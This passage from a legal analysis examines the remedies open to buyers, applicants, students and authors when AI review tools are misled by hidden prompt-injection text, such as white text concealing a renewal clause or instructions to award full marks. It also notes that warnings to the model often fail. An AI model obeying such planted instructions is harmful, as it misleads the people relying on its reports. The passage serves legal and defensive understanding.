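It is less certain that misleading a tool counts as misleading its user. In *Renault v FleetPro* (2007), a dispute over car discounts, an English judge accepted that someone can commit fraud by giving false information to a machine. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which concerned automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew to decide what knowledge to attribute to an automated trader. Neither case involved a language model. The buyer can also argue, more simply, that the tool passed the false report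 to a person who believed it.

The supplier will argue that the buyer should have read page 31, which is a weak defence in England. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), the court allowed a man to cancel a purchase even though he had been offered papers that would have revealed the truth and had not examined them properly. The *Restatement* has a similar rule unless the buyer was extremely careless. But some American courts refuse to help a business that relied on a statement contradicted by the contract it signed, so the result could depend on the state.

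The buyer must also prove that the hidden line made a difference. *Horsfall v Thomas* (1862) concerned a gun whose maker was said to have used a metal plug to hide a flaw. The buyer never inspected the gun, so the plug could not have deceived him. A buyer whose tool ignored the hidden line, or missed the renewal clause for some other reason, would have the same problem. The best evidence would be the original file, the tool's report and several new runs with and without the hidden line. Sagin advises lawyers to keep a suspicious file in its original form, because converting it can destroy the evidence.

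The buyer could also argue mistake. Courts rarely release a party from a contract because it alone misunderstood the terms, but they may do so if the other party knew. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when he meant a price per piece, and the buyer could not hold him to an offer that was obviously wrong. A buyer whose tool reported a one-year contract held a specific false belief that the supplier had tried to cause, which puts it in a much stronger position than a buyer who made no attempt to find out what the contract said.

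Sometimes the hidden text is a promise, like the sentence in white text about late-delivery penalties in the earlier example. A supplier could hardly enforce a hidden term against a buyer, because English and American courts ask what a reasonable reader would have understood from the document. It is less clear whether the buyer could enforce a hidden promise against the supplier. The buyer would argue that the supplier can't deny a promise it wrote, and the supplier would have to argue that its own text was never part of the deal.

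None of this helps much against a misleading definition in ordinary type, because the definition is one of the contract's terms. A buyer whose tool overlooked it will usually be bound by it. A false claim that the buyer's lawyers have already approved a clause is different, because it can be a misrepresentation even when it is visible. The buyer would still have to explain why it didn't ask its own lawyers.

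### Lawyers who rely on a review tool

A buyer who can't recover from the supplier may turn to the lawyers who reviewed the contract. A lawyer has to do the work with reasonable skill, whichever tools they use. Bush and Gray argue that failing to screen incoming documents, or to check important AI output, may breach a US lawyer's duties of competence and supervision, but they cite no case in which a lawyer was disciplined for missing a hidden prompt.

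Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large number of contracts need not always read every one, provided that earlier tests on a smaller set showed the summaries to be accurate. This is sensible for accidental errors, which are likely to appear at a similar rate in both sets. It gives little protection against manipulation, because a tool can summarise a hundred ordinary contracts correctly and still follow a hidden instruction in the next one.

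Existing rules on AI mostly deal with output, such as invented court cases. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Jones Walker advises also checking documents when they arrive, because reviewers can't tell from the output whose instructions the model followed. Smith adds that a draft contract or a witness statement written for the case deserves more suspicion than most emails and records that parties exchange in a lawsuit, which date from before the dispute, when nobody had a reason to plant instructions in them.

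Sagin suggests copying a document's text into a plain editor, which takes seconds and exposes any white text. He also recommends telling the AI tool to treat the document only as material to analyse, which he calls simple but effective. The Michigan State experiments on student answers give reason to doubt that this instruction is effective, because attacks often succeeded despite similar warnings.

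An organisation that uses AI also can't shift the blame to the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about a refund. But the customer in that case had bought a ticket from the airline. An author whose paper lost its place to a manipulated one usually has no contract promising an accurate ranking, and would struggle to identify a legal duty that the conference had broken.

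### Employers and automated hiring

Job applicants have stronger protection because discrimination law applies to recruitment. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case, Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that it discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions.

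In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed because Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Employers are still bound by discrimination law when they hand selection to another company, and under this theory that company may be liable too. In May 2025 she preliminarily approved the age claims as a collective action, which lets other rejected applicants aged 40 or over join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

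The case is about bias, not manipulation. An honest applicant who ranks below someone with a hidden list of skills has been treated unfairly, but discrimination law helps only if the unfairness is connected to a protected characteristic such as age or race. Defences against manipulation could create that connection. If one wrongly flagged files produced with software for blind people, for example, rejected applicants could argue that it discriminated against them.

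A second American lawsuit could do more to help an applicant whose own score is wrong. In January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold AI, another recruitment software company. They argue that its candidate scores are consumer reports, like credit reports. If a court agrees, applicants could ask to see their reports and dispute errors in them.

### The software supplier

An evaluator's claim against its supplier depends first on the contract between them. Business software contracts commonly exclude promises about the accuracy of results and limit compensation to the fees paid over a year or so. A company that pays $5,000 a year for a review tool might recover at most $5,000 of a $40,000 loss from a missed renewal clause.

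Courts don't always enforce such limits. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated the population of an English district, so the council set its local tax too low. The supplier's contract limited compensation to £100,000. The English courts found this limit unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a large company insured for far more. A court might enforce the same limit for a small supplier, and American courts are generally more willing to hold businesses to the limits they accept.

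American law also adds unwritten promises to a sale of goods, including a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. The law is unsettled on how far these promises apply to software used over the internet, and a clearly written disclaimer can usually remove them anyway.

Even without a disclaimer, the evaluator would have to show that the tool fell below a reasonable standard, and one successful hidden prompt doesn't prove this. Smith reports that suppliers say they treat uploaded documents as untrusted, but accept that no system can certify a file as free of injected instructions. A buyer is therefore more likely to get a promise of particular safeguards than one of immunity. Jones Walker suggests asking what the tool strips from a file, what it flags and whether it records the warning. Writing the answers into the contract would make a later claim much easier to prove.

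Advertising can also create liability. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. The commission said that testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text. A supplier who advertises a grader as impossible to manipulate would also need evidence for that claim.

Product liability, which lets people claim for a defective product without a contract, will rarely help. A new EU directive treats software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover a lost job, a wrong mark or money lost through a bad contract. American product liability law generally excludes purely financial loss too. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

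### When a score counts as a decision

People in the EU have rights against automated decisions whether or not anyone was at fault. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law permits them or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review, express their view and contest the result. A law that permits such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

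A company might try to avoid Article 22 by separating the score from the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued that it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would have little protection, because the bank wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would deny having made a decision.

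Recruitment is the closest parallel. If a software company scores applicants and an employer almost never interviews anyone who scores below 70, the score probably decides the matter in the same sense. A university that marks essays with its own AI grader differs from SCHUFA because the same organisation produces the score and makes the decision. If a teacher confirms every mark without opening the essays, the student can argue that no human really made the decision. Guidance from European data protection authorities supports this argument, since it requires a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the result and who actually considers the case.

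The court has not decided how serious the effect of an exam mark or a rejected paper must be for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. Failing a school-leaving exam would be a strong case because it can keep a student out of a university course. A weekly homework mark would probably be too minor. Companies have no rights under the GDPR, so a supplier whose contract offer received a low score couldn't use Article 22.

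The person can also ask how the system reached its result. In its 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company that ran the check had to explain in understandable terms how it had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority has to weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

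Students can use the same law to see their exam answers. The Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that written answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. A candidate can therefore ask for a copy, but the right to correct data doesn't allow them to improve an answer afterwards.

None of these rights lets an honest applicant displaced by manipulation see the successful competitor's file, which contains the evidence.

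The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows automated decisions more widely, although people can still demand human intervention and contest serious decisions. Sensitive data, such as health records, remains under stricter limits.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The GDPR mainly helps people after a decision, whereas the EU AI Act requires suppliers and evaluators to take precautions beforehand. The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties. The new start date depends on why a system is classed as high-risk, and the earlier date applies to all the forms of assessment that the Act lists.

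| Use | High-risk? | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting students or evaluating their learning | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Filtering job applications or evaluating candidates | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Helping a judge research and interpret facts or law | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Reviewing a contract between companies | Not listed | None |
| Reviewing a research paper for a journal or conference | Not listed | None |
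| Safety functions in products such as lifts and toys | Yes, under product rules | 2 August 2028 |

A tool like Galileu would probably be high-risk if it helped a judge in an EU court analyse a case. The same model would not be high-risk if the opposing lawyer used it, because the category covers only systems used by or for a court, or in similar forms of dispute resolution.

There are exceptions for systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as one that only sorts files by type. A supplier can't use these exceptions if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their performance at work. A system that ranks job candidates will usually profile them.

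The Act's rules on robustness come closest to addressing manipulation. Suppliers must make high-risk systems resistant to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the results. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden instruction to award full marks fits this description well. An abstract reworded to impress a model fits less clearly, because the text may be accurate and the author is allowed to submit it. The Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so technical standards and regulators will have to determine how much resistance is enough.

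Suppliers must also design the system so that a person can supervise it, ignore its output and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias in particular. The evaluator must assign this supervision to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep any automatic system records it controls for at least six months. Those records could show what text the model received, which is useful if someone discovers a manipulation months later. But the evidence on human checking suggests that an appointed supervisor may still not notice an omission.

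A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the evaluator to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even if a person made the decision with the system's help. The right is in a separate chapter from the postponed duties, so lawyers could disagree about whether it is also postponed until December 2027.

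A breach of the duties for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The person who received the wrong score gets none of this money and would have to claim compensation under national law or the GDPR.

### Challenging a mark or a review

Exam authorities disagree about whether a machine may mark alone. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, said in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work did not comply with its rules, so every student there gets a human judgment, at least formally. The organisation that represents the largest exam boards applies the same principle to coursework marked by teachers, who may use AI as an aid but remain responsible for the mark. Texas and Massachusetts let a machine score most essays and have people check some of them.

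Appeal routes also differ. In England, a school can ask the exam board to review the marking of a GCSE or A-level paper, and the mark can rise or fall. The reviewer looks for errors and may not change a mark just because another examiner might have been more generous. If the school is still dissatisfied, it can appeal to the board and then ask Ofqual to check whether the board followed its procedures. As in Massachusetts and Texas, a student normally needs the school or district to start the process.

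In England and Wales, the ombudsman for student complaints can't overrule academic judgment, such as an examiner's opinion of an essay, but a student whose mark came straight from an AI grader could argue that no academic had judged the work. This argument is plausible but untested, and a university could weaken it by having a lecturer approve each mark.

Authors can usually appeal to a journal's editor. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which many publishers have joined, expects its members to have a procedure for complaints and appeals. An author generally has to point to a factual error, a conflict of interest or a failure to follow the journal's rules, since disagreement with a reviewer is rarely enough. A false statement in an AI review that an experiment was missing would be good grounds, provided the journal shows the author the review.

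Conferences work to a fixed date and have less time for appeals. Many let authors answer the reviews before the decision, but afterwards authors can do little except submit the paper elsewhere. An author can use the reply to correct an unfairly harsh review of their own paper, but not to expose an inflated review of someone else's, because most conferences keep those reviews private. ICLR publishes its reviews, so a rejected author can at least read the reviews of accepted papers. But the conference may be over by the time the author has found a suspicious review and persuaded the organisers to investigate it.
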